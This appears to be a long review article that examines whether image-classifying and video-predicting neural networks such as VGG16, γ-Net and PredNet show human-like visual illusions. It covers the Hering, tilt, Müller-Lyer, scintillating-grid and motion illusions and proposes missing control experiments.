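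### Was VGG16 more sensitive to narrow angles?

The explanation holds only if VGG16 distinguishes narrow angles better than wide ones. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with pairs of crossed lines. They held one line still, turned the other slightly and measured how much the activity in an early layer changed. Turning a line on its own also changes the activity, so they repeated the measurement without the fixed line and subtracted the result. The remaining change, averaged over different orientations of the fixed line, was largest for narrow angles.

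Overlapping ink alone can't produce this result. Lines overlap more at narrow angles, so the same subtraction on raw pixels would make those angles the least distinguishable.

However, the network's design might produce the peak. The layer measured comes before VGG16 first shrinks the image, so each unit covers at most 5 by 5 pixels. Lines that cross at a narrow angle share more of these small windows than lines that cross at right angles. VGG16 also sets negative responses to zero, so a unit's response to two lines together may not equal the sum of its responses to each. An untrained network with random filters would have these properties too, and without the same measurement on one, it is unclear how much of the peak came from training on photographs.

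### What the missing controls would rule out

The evidence comes from one network and two figures. The error bars for the Zöllner figure show variation between pixels along a line, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between networks or decoders. Benjamin and colleagues also did not report tests of the Wundt figure, an untrained network or the quadrature filter alone. These omissions are understandable in a four-page conference paper, but each leaves open a different explanation.

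Testing with a Wundt figure would rule out an effect of position. Convolutional networks often treat the borders of an image differently from its centre, and a decoder might have learned to arch lines upward in the top half of the picture and downward in the bottom half. On the Hering figure, this fault would look like the human illusion. On a Wundt figure with its target lines in the same places, the fault would still bow them outward, whereas a human-like network would bow them inward.

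Testing an untrained network would show whether training on photographs contributed to the error. The drawings used to train the decoder could also have caused it. Straight lines placed at random cross at an angle θ with a frequency proportional to sin θ, so wide angles are more common than narrow ones. The average crossing angle is about 57 degrees, and only 13% of crossings are narrower than 30 degrees. A decoder that pulled uncertain estimates toward that average would overestimate narrow angles, even if the network had never processed a photograph.

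This is only a possibility, because Benjamin and colleagues used curved lines and did not report the distribution of crossing angles. If it is correct, angles above the average would look too narrow, so the tilts would reverse near the middle of each target line. With the dimensions of Vaughn and Eagleman's display, the reversal would come about 1.3 degrees from the middle. If natural scenes are the cause instead, acute angles should look too wide along the whole line. A researcher could also train a second decoder on drawings with many narrow crossings and see whether the bow shrinks.

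The quadrature filter needs a test because the decoder learned from its outputs. Near a crossing, the filter's window contains both the target line and a spoke. If the filter blends the two, its output leans toward the spoke, making the line appear to bow inward.

This matters because the paper does not specify whether the errors are measured from true horizontal or from the filter's reading. Suppose that at one crossing the filter reads 3 degrees toward the spoke and the decoder reads 1 degree toward it. The decoder's error is then 1 degree inward relative to true horizontal, but 2 degrees outward relative to the filter's reading. The outward error is in the same direction as a person's, even though the decoded line bends inward. Publishing the filter's readings alongside the decoder's would settle this.

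The filter alone may bend the lines outward. The decoder would then have learned the illusion from its training answers, and VGG16 would have contributed little. *A neuro-mathematical model for geometrical optical illusions* describes a model that bowed the lines outward using untrained filters, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss, although the bow also depended on the model's elastic sheet.

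The 2019 result is promising because the errors have the right direction and the angle measurements fit the proposed cause, but nobody has shown that this cause produced the errors.

### Training on rotated photographs

In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, Henderson and Serences (2021) trained 12 copies of VGG16 on ImageNet to test whether experience shapes a network. Four copies learned from upright photographs, four from photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees and four from photographs rotated by 45. A soft circular mask hid the borders of each picture, which would otherwise have added four straight edges.

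Henderson and Serences then measured Fisher information with thousands of images, each filtered to contain mainly one orientation. The networks trained on upright photographs were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical. In the networks trained on rotated photographs, the peaks in sensitivity shifted by the same angle as the photographs. Untrained networks were almost equally sensitive to all orientations. In their deepest layer they were slightly more sensitive near horizontal and vertical, but this bias was more than five times as strong in a standard trained VGG16.

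The first four to six layers had little or no bias with these images, which complicates the link with the Hering result, because Benjamin and colleagues had measured sensitivity to crossing angles in one of the first two layers. Henderson and Serences caution that the pattern across layers may depend on the test images, because fine gratings revealed many first-layer units that preferred horizontal or vertical. Still, this mismatch is another reason to repeat the angle measurement in an untrained network.

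In deep layers, sensitivity was highest about 5 degrees to either side of the most common orientations and dipped at the orientations themselves, whereas the p² rule predicts a single peak. Many units were narrowly tuned to exactly horizontal or vertical, and a unit's response barely changes with orientation at the top of its tuning curve. Henderson and Serences suggest that the network is better suited to detecting common orientations than to measuring them precisely. If crossing angles followed the same pattern, the bias might reverse for angles of a few degrees, but that would make little difference to a Hering figure like Vaughn and Eagleman's, where the narrowest crossing is about 21 degrees.

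The bigger limitation is that rotating a photograph doesn't change the angle between crossing lines, so these experiments can't test the proposed cause of the bowing. A test would need training images with a different mix of crossing angles, such as artificial scenes in which wide angles outnumber narrow ones. The slope of 1/p² would then be negative for acute angles, and the trained network should bow the Hering lines inward. Nobody appears to have tried this.

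Experimenters would also need to choose the categories carefully. Benjamin and colleagues pointed out that if a task depended on finding 45-degree angles, a network would represent those angles precisely even if they were rare.

### Common features come first in training

It is not obvious why a network would represent some features more precisely than others, since VGG16 has no internal noise when it processes an image and its inner layers have more units than the image has pixels. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* that the cause is how networks learn. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the error, and it learns common features sooner than rare ones.

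They demonstrated this with a very simple network that only had to reproduce small patches of photographs. It could have done this perfectly by copying every pixel, which would have made it equally sensitive to everything. During training, however, the network first learned the patterns that varied most between patches, each at a rate proportional to its standard deviation in the data. Whenever training stopped, the network was still more sensitive to those patterns. This agrees with Henderson and Serences's networks, where the preference for common orientations was generally strongest about a quarter of the way through training and then declined.

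Common features might also be more useful for the task, so the 2022 team separated the effect of frequency from that of usefulness. They trained a small network to sort gratings into 3-degree orientation bins, with some orientations appearing more often than others. They then corrupted the labels of the common orientations until every orientation carried the same total information. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations.

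The team also compared three trained classifiers: two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. All three were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, so this pattern can arise in networks with quite different designs. It vanished when the researchers shuffled the trained weights.

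A network's design also affects its sensitivity to orientation. Networks retrained on photographs rotated by 45 degrees kept part of their sensitivity to horizontal and vertical. The team found that one source of this preference was overlapping pooling, a step in which a network summarises overlapping neighbourhoods on a square grid. AlexNet uses overlapping pooling, so its 2019 measurements probably reflect the grid as well as the photographs. VGG16's neighbourhoods don't overlap, so this objection doesn't apply to the Hering test. Colour provided a cleaner comparison, because a square grid doesn't favour any hue. When the team shifted every hue in the training photographs, ResNet18's sensitivity shifted with them.

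None of these experiments measured crossing angles or tested a decoder on an illusion. They also weaken one step of the 2019 argument. The bias formula contains σ², so it gives no bias without noise. In a noiseless network, different angles usually produce at least slightly different activity, so a good enough decoder could read each angle correctly. Errors appear only if the decoder is limited, or if other parts of the drawing change the activity in ways the decoder cannot distinguish from a change of angle. The size of any Hering illusion therefore depends on the decoder as much as on the network.

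### Newer tests

The 2019 study is still the usual reference for illusions of this kind in classifiers. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) cited it in *Illusions in Humans and AI* as evidence that such networks have human-like biases, but described the illusions as brightness or size contrast. The study's geometric figures were in fact the Zöllner and Hering figures.

No newer study seems to have tested the Hering figure directly in a convolutional or transformer classifier. Recent work with the figure, such as *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), is about vision-language models.

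The closest follow-up, *Exploring Deep Neural Networks in Simulating Human Vision through Five Optical Illusions* (2024), used the Zöllner figure to compare 13 men with 12 trained networks, including VGG16. The men adjusted lines to match the tilt they saw, and their adjustments typically exceeded half a degree when the strokes were at 30 or 40 degrees. The researchers then drew pictures with these perceived tilts and compared each network's activity for the original and adjusted drawings. In all 12 networks, each original produced activity highly similar to that of its adjusted version.

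That is weak evidence of an illusion, because two drawings that differ by a fraction of a degree would look similar to almost any system, even one that only compared pixels. The researchers called the Zöllner result inconclusive. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks covered the whole pattern of lines and strokes and did not particularly emphasize the long lines that the men had judged.

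## Do networks share related illusions of angle and size?

Researchers have tested many more networks on related illusions than on the Hering figure. The most closely related is the tilt illusion, because a target line that seems to tilt by a different amount at each crossing will look curved. One network developed a human-like tilt illusion while learning to find the outlines of objects in photographs. The evidence that networks share human illusions of length and size is weaker.

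### A model of the cortex that tilts gratings

In the tilt illusion, a grating (a disc of parallel stripes) seems to tilt away from the stripes in a surrounding ring when the two sets of stripes are at similar angles. This effect is called repulsion. When the angles are very different, the grating seems to tilt slightly toward the ring's stripes, which is called attraction.

In 2018, David Mély, Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre of Brown University published a model of the visual cortex that produces both kinds of illusion. According to Brown University's *Brown researchers teach computers to see optical illusions* (2018), they adjusted the connections between model neurons until the neurons responded like those in the visual cortex of primates. They then tested the model on illusions that depend on context, including illusions of colour, and it made errors like people's. When they removed some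 connections, its errors matched people's less well.

Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent Neural Circuits for Contour Detection*, set out the model's equations. Its connections can either suppress a unit or boost it. In simplified form, the activity left after suppression is:

S = max(0, Z − (αH + μ)C)

Z is the signal the unit receives from the image, C is the suppression from its neighbours, H is the unit's own output so far, and α and μ are constants. If Z is 10, C is 4, α is 0.1 and μ is 0.25, a unit with no output yet loses 1, whereas a unit with an output of 5 loses 3. Suppression is therefore stronger the more active a unit already is.

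The boost does not grow with the unit's output in this way. When the grating and the ring have similar angles, suppression outweighs the boost, and the activity shifts away from the ring's angle, much as it does under lateral inhibition. When the angles are very different, the boost outweighs suppression, and the activity shifts toward the ring's angle.

### A network that learned to find outlines

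Linsley and colleagues built this circuit into a trainable network called γ-Net. They started with a VGG16 network already trained to classify photographs and added two kinds of connection. Horizontal connections link units within a layer, and top-down connections carry signals from deeper layers back to earlier ones. These connections make γ-Net a recurrent network. It processes each image in eight rounds, and the result of each round influences the next, whereas VGG16 is a feedforward network that passes an image through its layers once.

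γ-Net's task was to mark the outlines of objects in BSDS500, a collection of 500 photographs with outlines drawn by people. Its score combines precision P, the share of its marks that lie on real outlines, with recall R, the share of the real outlines that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With the full training set, γ-Net scored 0.802. BDCN, a leading feedforward network for the same task, scored 0.806, and people scored 0.803. γ-Net did better when training photographs were scarce. In a comparison without artificially altered copies of the photographs, γ-Net did about as well with 10% of the training set as BDCN did with all of it. γ-Net was slower to train, taking 1.8 seconds per image compared with 0.1 seconds for BDCN.

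To look for the tilt illusion, Linsley and colleagues froze both networks and trained decoders to estimate the angles of 100,000 gratings, none surrounded by a ring at a different angle. The decoders became almost perfectly accurate. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 images in which a ring at a random angle surrounded a grating at 45 degrees. γ-Net's decoded angles shifted away from the ring's angle when the two angles were similar and toward it when they were very different, as people's judgements do, but BDCN's showed neither effect.

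The repulsion is good evidence because simply mixing the two sets of stripes would have tilted the grating toward the ring's stripes, just as blurring a Hering figure bows its lines inward.

γ-Net and BDCN differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Linsley and colleagues therefore also trained cut-down versions of γ-Net. A version with only short-range horizontal connections showed repulsion without attraction. When the horizontal connections reached farther, both appeared. The researchers did not report either effect in a version that processed each image in a single round, which suggests that γ-Net's illusion depends on recurrence.

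However, γ-Net's circuit came from a model meant to explain illusions of this kind, so its design probably contributed to the result as much as the photographs did. Testing an untrained γ-Net would have helped to separate the two influences, but Linsley and colleagues reported results only for trained ones.

They did not test the Hering figure either. Repulsion would tilt the target lines in the right direction for an outward bow wherever the spokes cross them at narrow angles. Attraction complicates the prediction near the middle of each line, where the crossings are steeper. In Vaughn and Eagleman's display, the crossing angle is more than 60 degrees within about 1.2 degrees of the middle. If attraction applied there, the top of the arch would dip slightly. Thin crossing lines differ from a grating inside a ring, so γ-Net might not behave this way, but the test would be easy to run.

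### Training the illusion away

If the tilt illusion is a side effect of something useful, removing it should do some harm. Linsley and colleagues trained a γ-Net, keeping its decoder fixed, to give the true angle of a grating despite the ring. As a control, they trained another γ-Net in the same way on gratings that filled the whole pattern and caused no illusion.

Both networks got worse at finding outlines, but the corrected network worsened significantly more. Across the 200 test photographs, the difference between their scores had a t value of 13.57. Dividing by the square root of 200 gives 0.96, so the average difference was about as large as its standard deviation across photographs.

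The corrected network also tended to mark simple edges, while the control network favoured the boundaries of objects. This fits how an ordinary γ-Net processes a photograph of zebras: it marks the stripes in early rounds, and in later rounds the stripes fade and the outlines of the bodies remain. Suppression between nearby edges could help remove repetitive texture, and repulsion between gratings could be a by-product.

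However, the control network needed little change, because its decoder could already read gratings without a ring almost perfectly. The corrected network had to change more, and perhaps any change that large would have damaged its ability to find outlines. A stricter control would be a third γ-Net trained to exaggerate the illusion by the same amount. If its score fell just as far, the damage would come from the retraining, not from the loss of the illusion.

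### Sensitivity to angle in the cortex and in networks

Two feedforward classifiers share at least part of the human pattern. In *Context-dependent efficient sensory coding underlying the tilt-illusion in human visual cortex*, Zhang, Aguirre and Stocker (2024) tested ten people in a brain scanner, with 1,200 trials each. A grating appeared for 1.5 seconds inside a ring that contained either noise with no orientation or stripes tilted 35 degrees from vertical. After a delay, the person rotated a line to match the grating.

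Zhang and his co-authors measured how precisely people represent each angle, using Fisher information. They estimated it from the bias b in people's answers and their scatter σ:

J = (1 + b′)² / σ²

Here b′ is the rate at which the bias changes with the angle. Repulsion makes b′ positive around the ring's own angle. Suppose one grating is 5 degrees clockwise of the ring's angle and another is 5 degrees anticlockwise, and each seems to tilt a further 1.5 degrees away. The gratings are 10 degrees apart but look 13 degrees apart, so 1 + b′ is 1.3. If the scatter stays the same, J increases by a factor of 1.69, and the two angles become easier to distinguish.

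People were more precise at angles near the ring's angle than at the corresponding angles on the other side of vertical. Brain activity showed the same difference, most clearly in a group of areas beyond the earliest stages of the visual cortex, and to a smaller extent in areas V2 and V3. AlexNet and VGG16 were also more sensitive to angles near the ring's angle.

Zhang and colleagues attribute all three results to efficient coding. Neighbouring parts of a natural scene tend to have similar orientations, so the ring indicates which angles are likely inside it. An efficient code represents those angles most precisely, and the bias formula given earlier then predicts errors that point away from them.

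But they measured only how sensitive the networks were, not what angle a decoder would read from them. This may explain an apparent conflict with the γ-Net results. BDCN is built on a pretrained VGG16, yet its decoded angles showed no tilt illusion. Uneven sensitivity need not cause errors in a network without internal noise. BDCN had also been trained further on outlines, which may have changed how it represents angles.

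It is also unclear whether a network needs recurrence to show repulsion. VGG16 has no recurrent connections, and its decoded errors on the Hering figure were in the same direction as people's errors.

### Length and size

Illusions of length and size are less closely related to the Hering illusion, but they can show whether human-like errors are common in networks that classify photographs. Ward tested people and VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16, on four figures. On each trial, people saw an illusion above two simpler items, one the same size as the target and the other larger or smaller, and chose the better match. Ward took VGG19's choice to be the item that produced activity more similar to the illusion's in the last layer before the category labels.

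By varying the size of the second item, Ward estimated how far each target seemed to differ from its true size:

| Figure | People | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer, fins folded back along the line | 16% too short | 37% too short |
| Müller-Lyer, fins spread beyond the line | 22% too long | 5% too short |
| Ebbinghaus, large surrounding circles | 8% too small | 49% too large |
| Ebbinghaus, small surrounding circles | 9% too large | 59% too large |
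| Ponzo, upper line | 24% too long | No usable estimate |
| Vertical line beside an equal horizontal one | 1% too long | No usable estimate |

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the two versions of the line differed by 38 percentage points for people and by 32 for VGG19. The network's illusion was close to the human one in size, but its length estimates were too low for both lines.

Ward considered whether VGG19 had responded to the size of the whole drawing, but rejected the idea because VGG19 should then have overestimated both lines. That argument concerns the shift, but overall size could still explain much of the difference between the two versions, because only spread fins widen the drawing. Ward's lines were 150 or 200 pixels long, with fins of 20, 30 or 40 pixels. If the fins were at 45 degrees, spreading them would have made the drawings 14% to 38% wider, or 25% on average. This is most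 of the 32-point difference, so VGG19 may not have misjudged the line.

In the Ebbinghaus figure, the overall size of the drawing may explain why VGG19 overestimated both central circles by about half, as Ward suggested. But large surrounding circles usually make the whole drawing bigger, so they should have produced the larger estimate, and instead they produced the smaller one. The difference between the two versions was 10 points, compared with 17 for people. This effect is weak, but it is harder to explain by overall size than the Müller-Lyer effect.

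VGG19's failures on the last two figures are hard to interpret because the method also gave unusual results for people. The vertical line normally looks more than 1% too long, and Ward noted that the Ponzo effect was much larger than in earlier work.

Ward also tested VGG16 and InceptionV3, a deeper classifier with a more complex design. The deeper networks' choices were generally closer to people's, except on the vertical and horizontal lines. For the Müller-Lyer figure, InceptionV3's choices did not differ significantly from people's (p = 0.46). Three networks are too few to show that depth was the reason, since they also differ in other ways.

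*MindSet* used decoders to estimate the length of the line instead of comparing whole drawings, and found no Müller-Lyer illusion in most of 15 newer networks. The decoders were often unreliable, but the contrast with VGG19 is what you would expect if overall width had produced much of Ward's result.

Most of the 15 networks erred in the same direction as people on the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical curved shapes, placed one above the other, looks longer. However, some of the size estimates were about ten times too large. When a decoder is this inaccurate, the direction of its error is weak evidence that the network has the illusion.

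A network's training task may also affect its illusions. According to one theory of the Müller-Lyer illusion, people interpret the fins as the corners of rooms or buildings and misjudge the line's length because of the depth the corners imply. A convolutional network that had learned to estimate the heights of objects in a simulated three-dimensional space gave strongly biased estimates for Müller-Lyer figures. This fits the theory, but the network's developers did not compare its errors with people's on the same images. Ward proposed a similar test for the Ponzo illusion. If a network acquired the illusion by learning to recognise objects in depth or to navigate, that would suggest the same task contributes to the illusion in people.

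Jang and Sinha tested networks on the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus, Ponzo and Delboeuf illusions and decoded illusion-like errors from deeper layers. In the Delboeuf illusion, the size of a ring around a disc changes how large the disc looks. Jang and Sinha suggest that layered processing and long training on images may cause the illusions.

A simpler possible explanation is that the decoder fails to separate the target from the surrounding shapes. Units in deeper layers respond to larger parts of the image, so their activity depends on both. Jang and Sinha's preliminary report does not give error sizes or results for control images, which would help rule this out.

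### The scintillating grid in 51 networks

Most of these tests covered too few networks to show whether networks with stronger illusions are better at recognising objects or more like the brain. The largest comparison used the scintillating grid, a pattern of grey bars on a black background with a white disc at each crossing. As people move their eyes over it, dark smudges seem to appear and disappear inside the discs.

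Sun and Dekel (2021) devised the test in *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*. They darkened the grid's discs from white to black in small steps and measured how far a network's activity moved from its response to white discs. Without an illusion, this distance should keep growing as the discs get darker. But if the network represents white discs as partly black, its response to black discs may be closer to its response to white discs than its response to grey discs is.

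VGG-19 and another classifier, ResNet-101, both showed this reversal. For VGG-19, the distance peaked when the discs were at 45% of full brightness, then fell. The reversal was weaker when Sun and Dekel curved the bars, which also weakens the illusion in people. On average, it was absent when they removed the bars, moved them away from the discs or used ordinary photographs.

The position of the peak suggests another possible cause. The bars were at 50% brightness, so at 45% the discs almost blended into them. The image with grey discs might have differed most from the original because its discs had nearly vanished. Sun and Dekel drew a thin, brighter border around each disc to preserve its shape, and varied the background and the border's width. They concluded that a loss of contrast or shape fitted the results less well than an illusion did.

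The comparison with people was limited. The only observers were Sun and Dekel, who rated the strength of the smudges from 0 to 5. Their ratings reached half their maximum at a disc brightness of 45%, while the effect in the networks reached half its maximum at 30% for VGG-19 and 20% for ResNet-101. People also need to move their eyes to see the smudges, whereas these networks process a single still image. Sun and Dekel therefore described the result as an "illusion-like response".

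*Comparing Brain-Score and ImageNet performance with responses to the scintillating grid illusion* (Kraus, Verkerk and Keemink, 2025) extended the test to 51 networks. It defined the strength of the illusion as the reversal for the grid minus the reversal for the control images. For instance, if the distance from white was 0.30 for grey discs and 0.20 for black ones, the reversal for the grid would be 0.10. If the reversal for the control images was 0.02, the strength would be 0.08.

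Of the 51 networks, 41 showed a significant effect, including the two that Sun and Dekel had tested. The strength of the effect had almost no relationship with accuracy on ImageNet (r = −0.06) and little with Brain-Score (r = −0.15), a set of tests that compares networks with the brain and behaviour of primates. The correlation with Brain-Score accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

If the 51 networks were independent, a measured correlation of −0.15 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.41 and 0.13. That rules out a strong tendency for networks with high Brain-Scores to have stronger illusions. The real range is probably somewhat wider, because many of the networks belonged to the same families.

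The type of network mattered more. The VGG and ResNet families showed clear effects, while seven of the ten transformers without convolutional layers did not. Kraus and colleagues also found that networks with the effect differed greatly in how they represented the intermediate shades. Networks can therefore pass the same test for an illusion while processing the picture differently.

Kraus and colleagues suggest that Brain-Score may be incomplete because it misses something that this illusion measures. The Müller-Lyer results in *MindSet* are consistent with this, since most of its networks had high Brain-Scores but did not show the illusion. Alternatively, the grid test may be a poor measure of similarity to people. A comparison with more than two human observers would help to settle this.

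### Brightness and colour

Studies of brightness and colour illusions show that the direction of a network's error can depend on the task it was trained for. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues trained small networks to remove noise, remove blur or correct the colour of the lighting in photographs. One of their test images was the Dungeon illusion, in which identical grey squares look different because of the pattern around them. The noise-removing network shifted the squares' brightness in the same direction as people do, but the other two shifted it in the opposite direction.

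Scale could reverse the effect even within one design. When the noise-removing network had filters 15 pixels wide, shrinking the squares from 4 pixels to 3 reversed the direction of its error. A network tested at only one size could therefore match people by chance. The same risk applies to the Hering figure, so researchers should vary its size and line thickness before drawing conclusions from the direction of a bow.

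The results also depend on the measure. Gomez-Villa and colleagues later trained small restoration networks. The networks' output images mostly showed errors in the same direction as people's, but the colour-matching test showed errors in the opposite direction.

Image generators can also show illusions in the same direction as people. In *The Art of Deception* (2024), Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues ran such a model in reverse, turning a picture into noise step by step. The picture contained two identical grey squares, and partway through, the one on a white background became darker than the other, as it looks to people. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) describes work by Saha and colleagues in which networks trained to rebuild images from their edges reproduced filling-in illusions, where a brightness or colour seems to spread across a surface that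 doesn't contain it.

The table compares the main results by direction and size.

| Illusion | Network | Method | Same direction as people? | Similar size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | γ-Net | Orientation decoder | Yes, for repulsion and attraction | Similar pattern |
| Tilt | BDCN | Orientation decoder | No illusion | No |
| Tilt | AlexNet, VGG16 | Sensitivity to angle | Sensitivity matched; bias not measured | Not measured |
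| Müller-Lyer | VGG19 | Similarity to simpler items | Yes, but both lines too short | 32 points, compared with 38 |
| Müller-Lyer | 15 newer classifiers | Length decoder | Mostly no | No |
| Ebbinghaus | VGG19 | Similarity to simpler items | Weakly, but both circles too large | 10 points, compared with 17 |
| Ebbinghaus | 15 newer classifiers | Size decoder | Mixed | Mixed |
| Ponzo | VGG19 | Similarity to simpler items | No measurable illusion | No |
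| Jastrow | 15 newer classifiers | Size decoder | Mostly yes | Some estimates ten times too large |
| Four size illusions | ImageNet classifiers | Decoding across many units | Yes, in deeper layers | Not reported |
| Scintillating grid | 51 networks | Distance from white discs | Yes, in 41 | No shared scale |
| Brightness and colour | Small restoration networks | Output image | Yes, in about 80% of cases | Not comparable |
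| Colour | Small restoration networks | Colour matching | No, opposite | Some similar, some smaller |

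## Has any network been tested on the moving version?

Apparently, no network has been tested on the moving version. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and news sites in December 2026 found no study that tested a network on straight bars over expanding and contracting dots, though they could have missed one.

Researchers have tested networks on other illusions that involve motion. For example, the University of Cambridge's *Driving in fog* describes MotionNet, a network that makes the same error as people on "reverse-phi" displays, where moving dots swap between light and dark and seem to travel backward. These studies measured motion or position, not whether a line looked bent, so they are only indirect evidence about the Hering display. The most relevant studies used next-frame predictors, which learn from video to generate the next frame in a sequence.

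### A flashed bar beside a moving one

In Vaughn and Eagleman's display, the bars flashed on while the dots moved. The closest test of a network is in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2018). They used PredNet, a next-frame predictor in which each layer predicts its own input and passes on only the errors. This design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and learns from its mistakes. Their copy had learned from video from a car-mounted camera.

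PredNet was tested on the flash-lag effect, in which people see a flashed bar lag behind a moving bar when the two are actually in line. One bar turned by 6 degrees per frame, and a second bar flashed in line with it every six frames. In the pictures PredNet predicted just after a flash, the flashed bar lagged behind the turning one by an average of 6.8 degrees (standard deviation 2.0 degrees).

A simple rule, that PredNet moves what was moving and redraws the rest in place, nearly explains this. PredNet drew the turning bar only 1.4 degrees behind its true position, so it had moved the bar forward by 4.6 of the 6 degrees. If it had also redrawn the flashed bar in place, the gap would have been 4.6 degrees, which is close to the measured lag given the scatter. PredNet also tended to copy the last frame when shown still pictures of unfamiliar objects. With bars over expanding dots, it would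 therefore probably move the dots and redraw the bars in place, still straight.

### Still pictures that seem to turn

PredNet is better known for its response to Rotating Snakes, a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018), Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues trained PredNet on about 530,000 frames from cameras on the caps of people spending a day at Disney World. They then gave it 20 identical copies of the picture and measured the movement between the frames it predicted next.

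The predicted rings turned in the direction people see, but not in control pictures whose segments were arranged so that people see no rotation. The movement was very small, averaging 0.081 pixels in a picture with four rings, compared with 0.013 pixels in the control. All four rings turned at once, whereas people do not see rotation in the ring they are looking at.

In *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) checked how reliable the result was by training ten new copies of PredNet on the same video, each starting from different random weights. Four predicted rotation in the human direction, one predicted the opposite, and five predicted weak motion or no motion around the ring. If both directions were equally likely, at least four of the five rotating networks would match people 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that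 the design favours the human direction.

The networks passed one control, since none predicted rotation in the symmetrical version of the picture. They failed the others:

- People also see a greyscale version turn, but no network predicted this. Ten more copies trained on greyscale video failed too, so unfamiliarity with grey pictures was not the reason.
- In shaded bars, the motion people see depends on brightness, whatever the background. The original network's predictions depended on contrast with the background, and the new copies disagreed with one another.
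- In a colour version of another illusion, the Fraser-Wilcox, four of the new copies predicted clockwise rotation and four predicted anticlockwise rotation. People see it turn clockwise.

Kirubeswaran and Storrs suggest that low-contrast regions may fade sooner as PredNet extrapolates, and that the software measuring motion may register this uneven fading as movement. That would not explain the greyscale failure, but it is a reason to measure any bowing by tracing the bars in the predicted picture rather than with the motion software.

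Other work with predictors has been more encouraging. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) used predictors to create new patterns that also seem to move when people look at them. Nautilus' *AI Can See Optical Illusions* (2026) describes a predictor tested on Benham's top, a spinning black-and-white disc on which people see faint colours. The network's predicted pictures also contained faint colours, which changed with the direction of spin as they do for people. The Hering display would be a different kind of test, because the bow people see stays the same when the motion reverses.

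### Networks built to measure motion

Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten networks and models that estimate motion from a sequence of frames. They compared each one's output for Rotating Snakes with the flow of a ring that really turns:

ρ = Σ P·R / (‖P‖ ‖R‖)

P is the set of motion arrows the model produced, and R is the set for a true rotation. The score is 1 when all the arrows agree in direction and relative length, and −1 when they are all reversed. A model that only detects the whole picture sliding sideways scores 0, because its arrows agree with the rotation on one side of the ring and oppose it on the other.

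The researchers shifted the picture to imitate eye movements, which strengthen the illusion in people. Only one model, Dual, came close to what people see. Its scores were highest when the shifts imitated microsaccades, the tiny movements the eyes make while a person looks steadily at something. Even then, the rotation was patchy, and the red-green version often turned the wrong way.

Dual has one pathway for motion defined by brightness and another for motion defined by more complex patterns. Removing either pathway greatly weakened the illusion, as did removing certain kinds of training video. Every altered version still measured real rotation accurately, so a network can measure motion well even when the illusion is weak.

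Cheng, Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, compared possible causes across several illusions. Simple detectors of moving brightness were enough to reproduce the Ouchi illusion, in which a central patch seems to slide against its surroundings. Rotating Snakes also required the more complex pathway and recurrence, and none of the models reproduced a third illusion, central drift. A network's success on one motion illusion therefore does not reliably predict how it would respond to the moving Hering display.

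In *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, Maechler and Soni (2025) tested video networks on the double-drift illusion, in which a striped patch crosses the screen while its stripes drift at right angles to its path. People who view it out of the corner of the eye see the patch move diagonally. In the human visual system, early stages represent the true path and later stages the perceived one, so Maechler and Soni looked for the same change between the networks' early and late layers.

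Every layer's response to the illusory video was more like its response to videos with the same true path than to videos with the same perceived path, so the researchers found no sign of the illusion. Blurring the frames to imitate peripheral vision made no difference. The network they describe in detail had learned to recognise human actions, a task that seldom depends on the exact path of a small patch. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports a similar contrast in another study, where primate brains shifted spatial coordinates during an illusion and vision networks did not.

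### Predictions for the moving Hering display

Nobody has reported the tests described here, so the outcomes are predictions.

A still-image network such as VGG16 has no memory and processes each frame separately. A film of expanding dots played backward is a film of contracting dots with the same frames, so the network's average answer must be the same for both. Each frame could also be a picture of motionless dots. Scattered round dots have no consistent orientation, so the bars should come out straight whether the dots expand, contract or stay still. A bow in all three cases would suggest a biased decoder.

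**Averaged frames.** A researcher could instead give the same network the average of the frames shown over 80 milliseconds, about ten frames on Vaughn and Eagleman's display. Moving dots would leave streaks, while motionless dots would stay round. Expansion and contraction would again give identical results, because the order of the frames does not affect an average. If the network responds to streaks as VGG16's decoder did to printed spokes, the bars should bow outward for both and stay straight over motionless dots, as they do for people. If it blends the bars with the streaks, the bars should bow inward. Only the direction and size of the bow would be informative, since expansion and contraction must match.

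The streaks also have to be long enough for the network to detect. A streak's length is the dot's speed multiplied by 0.08 seconds. A dot 1 metre away moves at 0.68 degrees per second beside the end of a bar, which gives a streak of about 0.05 degrees. VGG16 normally takes pictures 224 pixels wide, so if the display were 17 degrees across, the streak would be less than one pixel long. The researcher would need larger pictures or faster dots.

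This test could also help show whether faster dots weakened the illusion in people because their streaks were fainter. In the averaged picture, a dot 0.05 degrees wide that travels 0.2 degrees leaves a streak only a quarter as bright as the dot. The researcher could lengthen the streaks while keeping their brightness constant, then repeat the test letting them fade naturally. If the bow grew at constant brightness but shrank with natural fading, faintness would plausibly explain the human result. Averaging could not explain why longer-lasting bars weakened the illusion, because a bar that fills the 80-millisecond window looks the same however long it stays on afterward.

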